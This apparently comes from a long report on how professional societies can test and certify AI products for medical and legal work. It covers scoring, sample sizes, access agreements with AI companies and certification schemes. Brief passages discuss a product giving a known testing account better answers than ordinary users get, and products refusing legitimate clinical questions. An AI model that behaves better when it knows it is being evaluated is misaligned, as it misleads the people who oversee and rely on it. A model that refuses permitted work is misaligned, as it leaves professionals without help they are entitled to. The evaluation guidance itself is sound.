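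AI judges can improve with a little training. Buckley and colleagues tested several on the diagnostic rubric, where physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched physicians' scores on no more than 30% of answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 68%. Training a smaller open model on physicians' scores for answers to two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. A hospital can run this model on its own computers, so a society could score answers to confidential cases without sending them to an AI company. The society would still have to choose the right panel of physicians, because the trained judge copies the preferences of the panel whose scores it was trained on.

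The common worry that judges favour their own answers now looks less serious. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency to do so, and in HealthBench-Psych the apparent favouritism disappeared after a correction for strictness. Leniency and missed dangers are bigger problems. Experts could first mark a few hundred answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's on each criterion. The judge could then mark the rest, while experts read every answer it flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

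### How many cases are enough

Suppose a society defines a severe failure as advice that could kill or permanently injure someone, and finds none in 100 cases. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 100 cases with no severe failures, the bound is 3.0%, so the society can't rule out a rate of one severe failure in every 34 answers.

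| Cases | Severe failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | just under 1% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | just under 0.1% |

A single failure therefore raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 cases to 473. The society needs to set its plan, including any extra cases, before testing starts. If it started with 299 cases and added another 174 only after finding one failure, a product with a true failure rate of 1% would have two chances to pass, and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

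Testing many products creates a similar problem. If 20 products each have a true failure rate of 1%, about one of them will, by luck, get through 299 cases without a failure.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence when the judge misses some. If a judge catches only 80% of severe failures, as the VERA-MH judges roughly did, a society would need 373 cases without a flagged failure, not 299, to show a severe failure rate below 1%.

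Each important group of patients or clients needs its own sample. If only 20 of the 299 cases involve children and the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for children is 14%. Showing a rate below 1% separately for five groups would take 1,495 cases with no failures. A society that can't collect that many should publish the bound for each group, so that a paediatrician can see how uncertain the result is for children.

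All these bounds apply to the mix of cases in the test. If a society includes a higher proportion of emergencies than its members see, the failure rate in the test may be higher than in ordinary work. The society can correct for this by weighting each type of case by how often it occurs in ordinary work.

### Why ratings are not cases

The formula also assumes that each case is independent, but several ratings of the same answer are not independent of each other. The 2,840 ratings at the ACR meeting covered only 117 reports, and the roughly 24 radiologists who rated each report were reacting to the same faults.

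Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-report correlation, ρ, which is 0 if ratings of the same report are no more alike than ratings of different reports, and 1 if they are identical. With m ratings per report, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the effective number of ratings is the actual number divided by the design effect. The organisers haven't published a correlation. If it was 0.3, the design effect was about 8, and the 2,840 ratings gave about as much information as 356 independent ones. For a result near 65%, that widens the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to about 5.

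Doubling the number of ratings per report would raise the effective number only to about 372. Even an unlimited number of radiologists couldn't raise it above 390, which is 117 divided by 0.3. Doubling the number of reports, with 24 ratings each, would raise it to about 712. After the first few markers, a society should therefore use its members' time on new cases.

Collecting more ratings of the same reports hardly helps in estimating the rate of severe failures. If none of the 117 reports had contained a severe failure, the upper bound on that rate would have been 2.5%, no matter how many radiologists had read them. The bound for the AI reports alone would have been higher, because radiologists wrote some of the 117.

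VERA-MH has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Bentley calculated the margins of error as if the 90 conversations were independent, but each of the ten fictional users appears in nine of them. If conversations with the same user had a correlation of 0.3, the 90 would provide only as much information as about 26 independent conversations. Rewording a question or asking it several times is a good way to measure how consistent a model is, but it likewise doesn't add new cases.

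### Where to set the threshold

A score becomes a pass or a fail only when the society sets a threshold. It could require a product to match a competent professional, to improve on professionals working without it, or to keep severe failures below a set rate. The invented example below shows how much the result depends on which threshold the society chooses. Three products advise family doctors on 299 medication reviews. A competent pharmacist gets 85% of the reviews right, doctors working alone get 76% right, and the society wants to show that severe failures occur in less than 1% of answers.

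| Product | Correct on its own | Doctors correct when using it | Severe failures | Which thresholds it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 1 | Matches a pharmacist |
| B | 82% | 86% | 0 | Improves on unaided work; stays under the ceiling |
| C | 70% | 76% | 0 | Stays under the ceiling |

The standard that a model must match a professional is easy to explain, and it suits a product that will work with little supervision. The society has to give professionals the same cases, though, because a fixed pass mark can be higher than professionals score. The radiologists who took mock examinations, for example, failed most of them. The society also has to decide in advance how far below the professionals a model can score and still pass. At the ACR meeting, the acceptance rate for the AI reports was 14 points lower than for the radiologists' reports, so Harrison.rad.1 would have failed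 with any reasonable margin.

A harm ceiling protects patients from the worst errors but can let a useless product pass. Product C passes although it doesn't help doctors, and a chatbot that refused every question might pass too. Improvement over unaided work is usually the best main threshold for a tool that professionals supervise, because such a tool is meant to improve their work. A society could combine this threshold with a harm ceiling, and then only product B would pass.

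### Testing the professional and the product together

Product A scores highest of the three on its own, yet doctors do slightly worse with it than without it. Per 100 reviews, it is right 90 times, but doctors wrongly overrule it 16 of those times. They catch only one of its ten mistakes, so they end up with 75 correct decisions. Product B is right only 82 times, but it shows the guideline behind each recommendation, so doctors can check it more easily. They wrongly overrule it six times and catch ten of its 18 mistakes, which gives 86 correct decisions.

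Real trials have found a similar gap. In a 2024 randomised trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than they did. In the same group's 2025 trial, access did improve physicians' decisions about managing patients. GPT-4 is long out of date, but how much a newer, higher-scoring model helps still depends on whether doctors accept its correct answers and notice its mistakes.

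A model judge can't replace such a trial. Buckley and colleagues trained a judge that reproduced the scores from both of Goh's trials, but it couldn't reproduce how the physicians had worked with GPT-4. The team concludes that physicians will remain essential for measuring effects on decisions and workflow.

A society could run a trial of this kind by randomly assigning members to work through the same cases with or without a product. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 76% to 86%, it would need about 240 independent answers in each group. If each doctor answered ten cases and answers from the same doctor had a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 46 doctors per group. The ACR found 113 radiologists at a single meeting, so a large society could probably recruit enough members to test one product, but probably not every product its members use.

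## Getting access to the models

To run a trial like that, a society needs a product that it can legally test and that won't change until the last doctor has finished. Anyone with a credit card can buy much of what this requires. Answering other questions requires information that only the model's developer has, and the developer can refuse to share it.

### Five levels of access

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
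|---|---|---|
| Public chat interface | Does ChatGPT, as members use it today, give safe doses for children? | Will it give the same answers next month? |
| Programming interface | How often does this dated version of the model get the dose wrong? | Does ChatGPT, with its own instructions and search tools, make the same mistakes? |
| Version with safeguards removed | Does the model know little about poisons, or does it refuse to share what it knows? | What would a member with an ordinary account see? |
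| Internal records and training information | Did the training data include the society's questions? | What do staff do when the records show a problem? |
| Staff-like access inside the company | How do staff decide that a health feature is ready for release? | Do patients do better when doctors use it? |

The chat interface is the only one of the five that shows exactly what members see, but testing it is slow. Someone has to paste in each case and save the answer, as Vishwanath and colleagues did with the two clinical products. At three minutes per case, 299 cases take about 15 hours for each product, not including marking. The company may also change the product during testing, and the product may use earlier chats in later answers. A society should therefore turn off the product's memory, start a new chat for every case and finish within a few days.

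A programming interface (API) lets the society's own software send questions to the model. The software can run all 299 cases overnight and repeat them to see how much the answers vary. Many developers offer snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model, so a second team can test the same version until the developer retires it. Some model names always refer to the newest version, so the society has to request a specific snapshot and record which one it used.

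The API usually provides the model without the consumer product's instructions, search tools and memory. OpenAI's comparison on HealthBench Professional showed that such additions can change the score. One solution is to run every case through the API and a random 50 through the chat interface as well. If the two sets of answers differ much in quality, the API score doesn't describe what members are using.

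Those two levels are enough for most tests of professional accuracy. The Nevada lawyers who reviewed ChatGPT needed only the product, and a society could count dosing errors or invented cases with the same access. But paying customers don't normally get unreleased models, so a society's results come out after members have started using the product. Customers also don't get reliable warning before each change to a chat product, or records of what other people ask, which would help a society choose realistic cases.

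General safety evaluators often need versions of a model with the safeguards removed, because a criminal might find a way around them. A professional society rarely needs such versions, since its members will use the model with its safeguards. The exception is when a product refuses many legitimate questions and the society wants to know whether the model could have answered them well.

Training information would show whether a society's test questions were in the model's training data. The society could ask the developer to search the data for them, instead of inferring memorisation from a gap between the model's scores on public and secret questions. It would still have to trust the developer's search unless its own staff could run it.

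Staff-like access serves a different purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release misses some of the most severe risks. A model might cause harm while only the company's employees are using it, and the risk depends heavily on how the company monitors it. Those are good reasons for safety evaluators to work inside the company, but they matter less to a college of family doctors, whose members would get wrong dosing advice only from a product they can buy.

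### One model, two variants

A society also has to state which variant of a model it tested. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

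Suppose a college of toxicologists asks each variant 100 questions about poisoning, and Mythos answers them all and gets 80 right. Suppose Fable refuses 15 because they resemble questions about making a poison, and gets 80% of the other 85 right, or 68. The underlying knowledge is the same, but a doctor in an emergency department would get 12 fewer correct answers from Fable. If the report named only "Claude 5.2", the doctor wouldn't know which score applied. The report should therefore name the variant and state any setting that controls how long the model works on an answer.

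### Terms of use and account bans

The main companies' terms favor testing through the API. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred people from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically. Anthropic's consumer terms barred automated access except through an API key or with the company's permission. A society that used a script to paste 299 cases into either chat product would have risked breaking the contract, but a volunteer pasting them in by hand would not have broken these rules. Companies revise their terms often, so the society should keep a dated copy of the current version and have a lawyer read it.

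Some software contracts also restrict benchmarking. Such clauses date back to the 1980s, when Oracle stopped customers from publishing performance tests after the computer scientist David DeWitt published an unflattering one. Google Cloud's terms have been milder, allowing customers to publish results if they disclose enough for others to replicate the test. A society that wanted to keep its questions secret would need a written exception even to that condition.

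Research on sensitive subjects can also get an account suspended. If a psychiatric society sent 300 messages about suicide in one night, a company's automatic filters could easily mistake them for misuse. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour with two parts. Companies would promise not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and followed rules for reporting their findings. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent body could help decide who qualified. A society shouldn't assume it has either protection unless the company has agreed in writing.

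The society could ask for that agreement before it starts, but then the company would know which account to watch and could, in principle, give that account better answers. A simple check is to have 30 members each enter ten of the cases from their own accounts. If the answers they get are clearly worse than those from the declared account, the society should find out why before it publishes anything.

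### Patient and client records

Privacy law can be a bigger obstacle than the company's terms. Under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, a hospital generally needs a contract with the AI company before it can send the company identifiable records. It doesn't need the contract if it removes 18 kinds of identifier or has an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. European and British law is stricter in that a record with a code in place of the name usually still counts as personal data for anyone who holds the key.

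The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A client might consent to get a contract drafted faster, but has little reason to consent so that a bar association can use the information in a benchmark.

OpenAI has used conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user opts out, but has used API data only if the customer opts in. A society that tested through members' personal accounts without opting out could expose a patient's record and contaminate its own benchmark. For cases that can't leave the hospital, the society could test a model with downloadable weights on the hospital's own computers, but the results would not apply to ChatGPT.

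### Testing legal products without the vendor's help

The best-documented dispute over access concerns a Stanford study of legal research products. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* and registered their plan before running the test. They wanted to check vendors' marketing claims, including LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations."

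The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, the main research product from LexisNexis. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its equivalent, AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw, so the researchers tested another of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a library of guides, templates and checklists. Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Critics called the comparison unfair, according to LawNext (2024). Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the product for something it wasn't meant to do.

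Stanford says that Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access when the work began. The company's account is compatible with this. It says that it saw the paper a few days before publication, told the researchers that Westlaw's product would suit the study better, and gave them access to it. The researchers then added Westlaw to the study.

| Product | Accurate answers | Answers with hallucinations |
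|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |

Ask Practical Law AI, the substitute for Westlaw's product, declined to answer most of the questions, which lowered its accuracy but also gave it fewer chances to make something up. A lawyer who relied on the first version of the study would therefore have underestimated both how often Westlaw's product was right and how often it hallucinated.

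Thomson Reuters also disputed the new figures. Practice Source reported the company's claim that its own tests had found an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". Thomson Reuters said two lawyers had graded the answers to hundreds of real research questions. The two results differ by 48 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance with 200 questions. Differences in the questions and the marking probably explain the gap. Stanford counted any false statement as a hallucination, as well as any citation of a real source that didn't support the claim, and some of its questions contained deliberate mistakes for the product to correct. Thomson Reuters could choose questions typical of its customers, but it also had an interest in a high score.

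LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted it and that it had released a better version before the study came out. Any test run without the vendor's help is open to that kind of objection. The testers may use the wrong product, an old version or settings that no customer would choose, and each tends to lower the score.

### Testing with consent

The Vals AI studies avoided those mistakes by getting vendors to agree first. Vendors could then make sure that Vals AI tested the right product and had less reason to dispute the result. But they could also decline. LexisNexis withdrew from the February 2025 study, and vendors in that study chose which tasks to enter. The October study lacked the three largest legal research platforms, including Westlaw/CoCounsel, the legal product that Texas attorneys used most.

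A vendor that expects a low score has the most reason to stay away, so the products that remain are likely to be better than the average product. Suppose six products would score 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85, an average of 72.5. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises to 77.5, and a lawyer who uses one of the missing products may assume it would score about the same. Vendors may also prepare for a test they know is coming, which raises the scores of those that stay. There is no evidence that the vendors in the Vals AI studies left because of poor scores, and they may have had other reasons, such as objections to the method.

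A society can reduce both kinds of bias by buying each product as an ordinary customer, if the contract allows testing, and showing the vendor the questions the product got wrong before publishing. The vendor could point out a wrong setting or an error in the reference answer, but couldn't withdraw. If a society needs consent, it should ask vendors to commit before they see any scores. The final report should name every vendor that refused or withdrew.

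General-purpose products are easier to test this way than legal ones. Magesh and colleagues note that legal AI products have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are sold to the public, so a bar association that can't get permission to test Westlaw can still measure the risks its members take when they use ChatGPT instead.

### What safety evaluators obtained in late 2026

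General safety evaluators have recently gained much more access to AI companies' models than any customer has. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

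In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the main terms. OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors", each with its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives details of its agreement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes at length from Apollo Research's statements about its own.

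| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and test results, including for unreleased models | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
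| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what belongs in each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees told it | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

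Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same complaint about the whole OpenAI programme, because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

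Wider access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

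METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected METR's conclusions. Transluce can do the same, and it will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. The right to disclose these limits is more useful to readers than a promise of full access, because the disclosures help them see which conclusions to treat with caution.

### Could a professional society get such an agreement?

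None of the evaluators in these agreements is a professional society, and no society seems to have announced a comparable agreement. A society that wanted one would first have to meet Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, which include independence, meaning that they can't hold shares in the company, and expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong. A college of physicians knows medicine but would probably have to hire or borrow people with that expertise.

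A professional society would also need good security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security afterwards. A medical society holding unreleased models and patient records would be at least as attractive a target.

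Most societies would do better to ask for less than working inside an AI company or seeing its training methods. A society could ask for two weeks with the final version of a product before release, notice of major changes, and monthly counts of its members' questions by type. OpenAI says it has let outside evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the examples it gives for GPT-5 concern dangerous abilities and deception, not the quality of medical or legal work.

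Redactions should also be less of a problem. A finding that a chatbot recommended a lethal dose in four of 299 cases would not help competitors build a better model, so the developer would struggle to justify hiding it on competitive grounds. The agreement should still give the society the right to publish unfavourable results, list in advance what the company can redact, and let the society disclose any refusal. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, is a starting point.

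The developer would need a reason to agree. A society can offer difficult cases, experts to grade the answers, and a result that its members would trust more than the company's own. It can also publish without the company's help. Thomson Reuters refused Stanford access three times and agreed only when publication was days away, so a society that has already tested the public version of a product is in a stronger position to ask for early access to the next version.

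## From a test result to a certificate that stays valid

Once a product has scored above the threshold, a society can publish the result and stop there, as NAMI plans to do with mental health chatbots. Certification is a bigger commitment because a doctor who sees the society's mark in March will assume it applies to the product on sale then, even if the society finished testing the previous September.

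### The steps of a certification scheme

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, mostly governs the certifier's conduct. It would apply to a medical college much as it applies to a laboratory that certifies kettles. In this example, the applicant is product B, the hypothetical adviser that helped family doctors with medication reviews.

The developer applies to certify a particular version of its model for a particular use. The college checks that it has people competent to judge that use, and turns the application down if it doesn't. Its written requirements must also be precise enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict. "Safe for clinical use" is too vague, but "no severe failures in 299 medication reviews" is precise enough if the college has defined a severe failure.

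The college can run the tests itself or pay an outside laboratory, but it is responsible for the result either way. Someone who took no part in the testing then decides whether to certify the product, because testers who have spent two months with it may excuse a narrow failure. The standard also bars certifiers from acting as consultants to their clients. A college that had helped the developer rewrite product B's instructions couldn't then certify it.

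If product B passes, the developer signs an agreement on how it may display the mark, and the college lists the product in a directory. The developer must accept periodic surveillance for as long as it uses the mark. Most societies will be less familiar with surveillance than with testing. Certifiers of electrical goods do it by sending inspectors to factories without warning, while the college would rerun some of its cases. If the product no longer met the requirements, the college could suspend the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

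IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme already takes AI products from assessment to a mark, but for ethics and not for accuracy.

### What one certificate could cover

This is what the invented college might issue for product B.

| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product | Product B, version 4.2, web interface, in English |
| Model | The developer's snapshot of 1 September 2026, with web search off |
| Use | Suggesting changes in a medication review; a family doctor makes the decision |
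| Patients | Adults in England who take five or more regular medicines |
| Effect on doctors | 86% of reviews correct with the product, 76% without it |
| Severe failures | None in 299 reviews (95% upper bound just under 1%) |
| Not covered | Children, pregnancy, emergencies, use by patients, and all other questions |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| Ends early if | The developer changes the model, instructions or drug database, or a monthly rerun finds a severe failure |

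If medication reviews make up 5% of doctors' questions to the product, the certificate doesn't cover the other 95%, such as a question about a child's rash. Extending the certificate to children or pregnant patients would require a new set of cases for each group.

A logo alone on the developer's home page would omit all of these conditions. The mark should therefore show the use and the expiry date ("Medication reviews, adults, to May 2027") and link to the directory, where a doctor can check whether the certificate is still in force.

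Approval is easy to misread even without a logo. A New York court system policy controls which AI tools judges and staff may use. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that approval by the courts' technology division means a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. The same policy deems general-purpose tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. A court clerk who saw only the list of approved tools could easily mistake approval for a judgment that a tool suits the task.

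### Mammography, from voluntary scheme to federal law

One of the ACR's voluntary schemes has already become part of a legal requirement. The ACR began accrediting mammography facilities in 1987, two years after a federal survey found wide variation in image quality and radiation dose. Facilities sent in patients' mammograms for radiologists to review, along with an image of a phantom, a standard test block containing 16 objects that imitate features of breast disease: six fibres, five groups of specks and five masses. To pass, the phantom image had to show at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three masses. In the early years, roughly 30% of applicants failed their first attempt.

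That failure rate suggests that the scheme could distinguish good facilities from bad ones, and those that failed could fix the fault and reapply. But a facility that expected to fail could choose not to apply. Congress ended that option with the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. Since October 1994, facilities have needed a federal certificate to operate, and to get one they must pass a review by an accrediting body that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. For most facilities, that body is the ACR.

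The certificate lasts three years, and inspectors visit every year. The radiation dose for a standard breast can't exceed three milligrays per exposure, and radiologists have to read at least 960 mammograms every two years. The ACR contributes the expertise, and the government can close a facility.

The scheme works partly because mammography has one purpose and its equipment changes slowly, so a machine that passes in January is usually unchanged in June. Every facility can also use the same type of phantom year after year, because reuse doesn't make the test easier to pass. A secret set of test cases is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it loses its value once developers have seen it and can train a model on it. When a doctor uses ChatGPT on a phone, there is no facility to inspect, and no equivalent law requires the product to be certified.

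Even this scheme doesn't guarantee accurate diagnoses. It covers equipment, images and qualifications, and it requires facilities to track their outcomes, but it sets no minimum share of cancers that a radiologist must find.

### The dental seal

The American Dental Association (ADA) has awarded its Seal of Acceptance since 1931. No law requires a toothpaste to have the seal, but companies apply for it because shoppers recognise it. In 1960 the ADA endorsed Crest's evidence on tooth decay, and within about two years Crest was the best-selling toothpaste in America.

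The company submits laboratory or clinical evidence for a specific claim. A fluoride toothpaste has to release its fluoride, and it can't score above 250 on a standard abrasiveness scale. For mouthwashes that claim to reduce gum inflammation, ADA guidelines have called for two clinical trials of at least six months each. The seal lasts five years, but a company that changes the formula has to resubmit the product.

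Those rules suit a product with a fixed recipe and a narrow claim. If a mouthwash's recipe changed every two months, the version tested in a six-month trial would be off the market before the trial ended. An AI product can change that often, and its users expect it to do far more than a single claim could cover.

The ADA also used to give its seal to products that dentists buy for their own practices. It ended that part of the scheme in 2007 and turned to publishing comparative reviews for dentists. This is a useful precedent for AI because professionals choosing a tool for work can read a table of results and don't need the simple mark that supermarket shoppers do.

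### When the model changes

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a stress test of AI models on medical benchmarks. Gu (2025), which appears to be a preprint of the study, reported that leading models could often guess the right answer without essential information, but that slight changes in wording could confuse them. Critics objected that the published study used old models. Within days, others ran its open code on newer models, and the reported score was 79 out of 100 for a newer model, compared with 69 for an older one.

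The critics were right that the original scores no longer described the best models. But a ten-point gain doesn't show that the weaknesses were gone, and nobody could have measured the gain so quickly if the researchers had kept their code private.

About nine months passed between the preprint and the journal article. No full account of the ACR's chest X-ray exercise has appeared 19 months after the meeting. AI companies release new models much faster than this. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared in Vals AI's results of 5 November 2026, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 the same month. A society that tested Fable 5.1 then and took nine months to publish would release its result in the summer of 2027.

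One remedy is to pin the product to a snapshot. The developer of product B would promise to keep using the tested model until the certificate expired. A company that uses another company's model through an API can do this as long as the model's maker doesn't retire the snapshot. A society can't count on it for ChatGPT, because OpenAI decides when to replace the model. Pinning can also harm patients. If a new model makes half as many dangerous mistakes, doctors who follow the certificate will still be using the old one.

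Expiry dates are simpler because the society doesn't have to detect every change. But if a product changed one month into a six-month certificate, the certificate would be out of date for the other five. An expiry date therefore works best as a backstop, alongside requiring the developer to report changes.

Automatic reruns can shorten the time between a change to a product and a new test result. Product B originally got 245 of its 299 reviews right. Suppose a new version gets 233 right. From the totals alone, this drop of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the college gave both versions the same cases, so it can look at the 28 whose result changed. Eight went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time.

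The college would first need to test the old version twice, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. It should also read every newly wrong answer, because a new version could improve on 12 routine reviews, get worse on 12 dangerous ones and end up with the same score.

Not every change justifies a full retest. The college could publish a schedule like this one with its requirements.

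| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New colours or page layout | Developer reports it; no retest |
| New instructions or search source | Rerun all cases without doctors |
| New model | Suspend the mark, rerun all cases, and repeat the trial with doctors if the answers differ much |
| New prescribing guideline | Correct the reference answers and rerun the affected cases |
| Report of serious harm | Investigate at once; suspend if the fault recurs |
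| Expiry date | Retest with some new secret cases |

The FDA already uses a related idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can describe planned changes and the tests each must pass, then make those changes without a new application. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. DHInsights reports that the paper raises the possibility of repeating benchmarks periodically, because performance can drift when patients, data or the underlying model change.

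With these remedies, a society could keep a certificate current for a product whose developer cooperates, but it can honestly offer only a dated test result for a consumer chatbot that changes without notice.

### Judging the workplace

A society can avoid much of the version problem by judging the hospital or firm instead of the product. The American College of Radiology (ACR) chose this approach for imaging. In 2026 its council approved a practice parameter on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The parameter covers how sites choose AI tools, test them before use, monitor them and protect patients' privacy (ACR, 2026).

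Sites that follow such practices can apply to become an ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). They need a governance group and an inventory that records the version and intended use of every AI tool. They also have to test each tool locally before use, watch for declining performance and define when to stop using it. The ACR launched the programme in the United States in 2024 and recognised the first sites abroad in 2026.

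Local testing matters because the same product can be much less useful in a different hospital. The fracture software in the earlier example caught 92% of fractures and cleared 95% of X-rays without one. In a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients have a fracture, it raises 184 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are correct. In a hospital where only 50 of every 1,000 have a fracture, it raises 46 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so only 49% are correct. Radiologists at the second hospital may start to ignore the software. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes this as a common problem and suggests that sites reset expectations or consider another product.

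ARCH-AI is weaker than mammography accreditation in one important respect. Sites attest that they meet the criteria, which deliberately leave them room to choose their own arrangements, whereas in mammography, reviewers look at the facility's images. A patient who sees the ARCH-AI badge learns that the hospital has vouched for its own procedures, not that the American College of Radiology (ACR) has checked the AI's answers. Before the 2026 annual meeting, the ACR said its council would consider developing a concept for a matching accreditation programme, which could add outside checks.

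Williams makes a broader objection to relying on procedures. New York's courts and bar associations ask lawyers to understand the limits of AI tools, but the error rates lawyers would need for this don't exist. The institutions rely instead on training, checklists and duties to review. A law firm could follow all of these procedures and still not know how often its chatbot overlooks a controlling case. Reviewing the draft won't reveal the omission, because nothing in the text points to the missing case.

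Workplace accreditation therefore complements product testing well but is a poor substitute for it. A small practice can be expected to keep a list of its tools, so that it knows whether a published warning applies, but not to discover by itself that a model recommends unsafe doses.

### How the Assess-AI registry works

Assess-AI, the ACR's registry, supplies some of the evidence that procedures alone can't. It compares what an AI tool reported with what the radiologist later wrote.

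For example, a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain examines a head scan and reports "bleed" or "no bleed". The hospital removes the patient's identity and sends the registry the tool's output, the radiologist's report and details such as the scanner model. A large language model then labels the report according to whether the radiologist found a bleed. If the label matches the tool's output, the registry counts the case as concordant.

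The hospital gets a dashboard that shows its concordance over time and compares it with other sites. When the tool and the report disagree, a reviewer at the hospital can identify the patient, open the scan and decide which was right. The registry never needs the patient's name because this review happens inside the hospital. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers concordance. A hospital could find the cause by filtering its results by software version, then raise the problem with the vendor.

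High concordance isn't the same as high accuracy. Here are invented results for 1,000 scans.

| | Report: bleed | Report: no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| AI: bleed | 45 | 15 |
| AI: no bleed | 5 | 935 |

The tool and the reports agree on 980 scans, or 98%. But a tool that never reported a bleed would agree on 950, or 95%, and would be useless. The hospital should therefore look separately at the 50 scans where the radiologist found a bleed. The tool missed five of them, or 10%.

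The 935 scans in the last cell could also include bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed. The hospital wouldn't find them by reviewing disagreements. If radiologists see the AI's output before they write their reports, they may repeat its mistakes, which would raise concordance while making care worse. Checking a random sample of the concordant cases would help expose these shared errors.

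Assess-AI covers at least a dozen uses, including blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, neck fractures, breast density and bone age. For nearly all of them, the AI's output is a yes or no, a category or a number. In July 2026, the American College of Radiology said it expected to extend the registry to models that draft whole reports "in the very near future."

That extension looks feasible. Software could split both the draft and the signed report into separate findings, such as "small nodule, left lung, new", and compare them one by one. It would have to ignore changes in style and count a change from "left" to "right" as serious.

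The harder problem is that the signed report begins as the AI's draft. A tired radiologist who signs it unchanged produces perfect concordance, even if the draft missed a tumour. For an independent comparison, the registry would need a second radiologist to read some of the scans without seeing the draft. Even 20 scans per site per month would give 12,000 a year across 50 sites.

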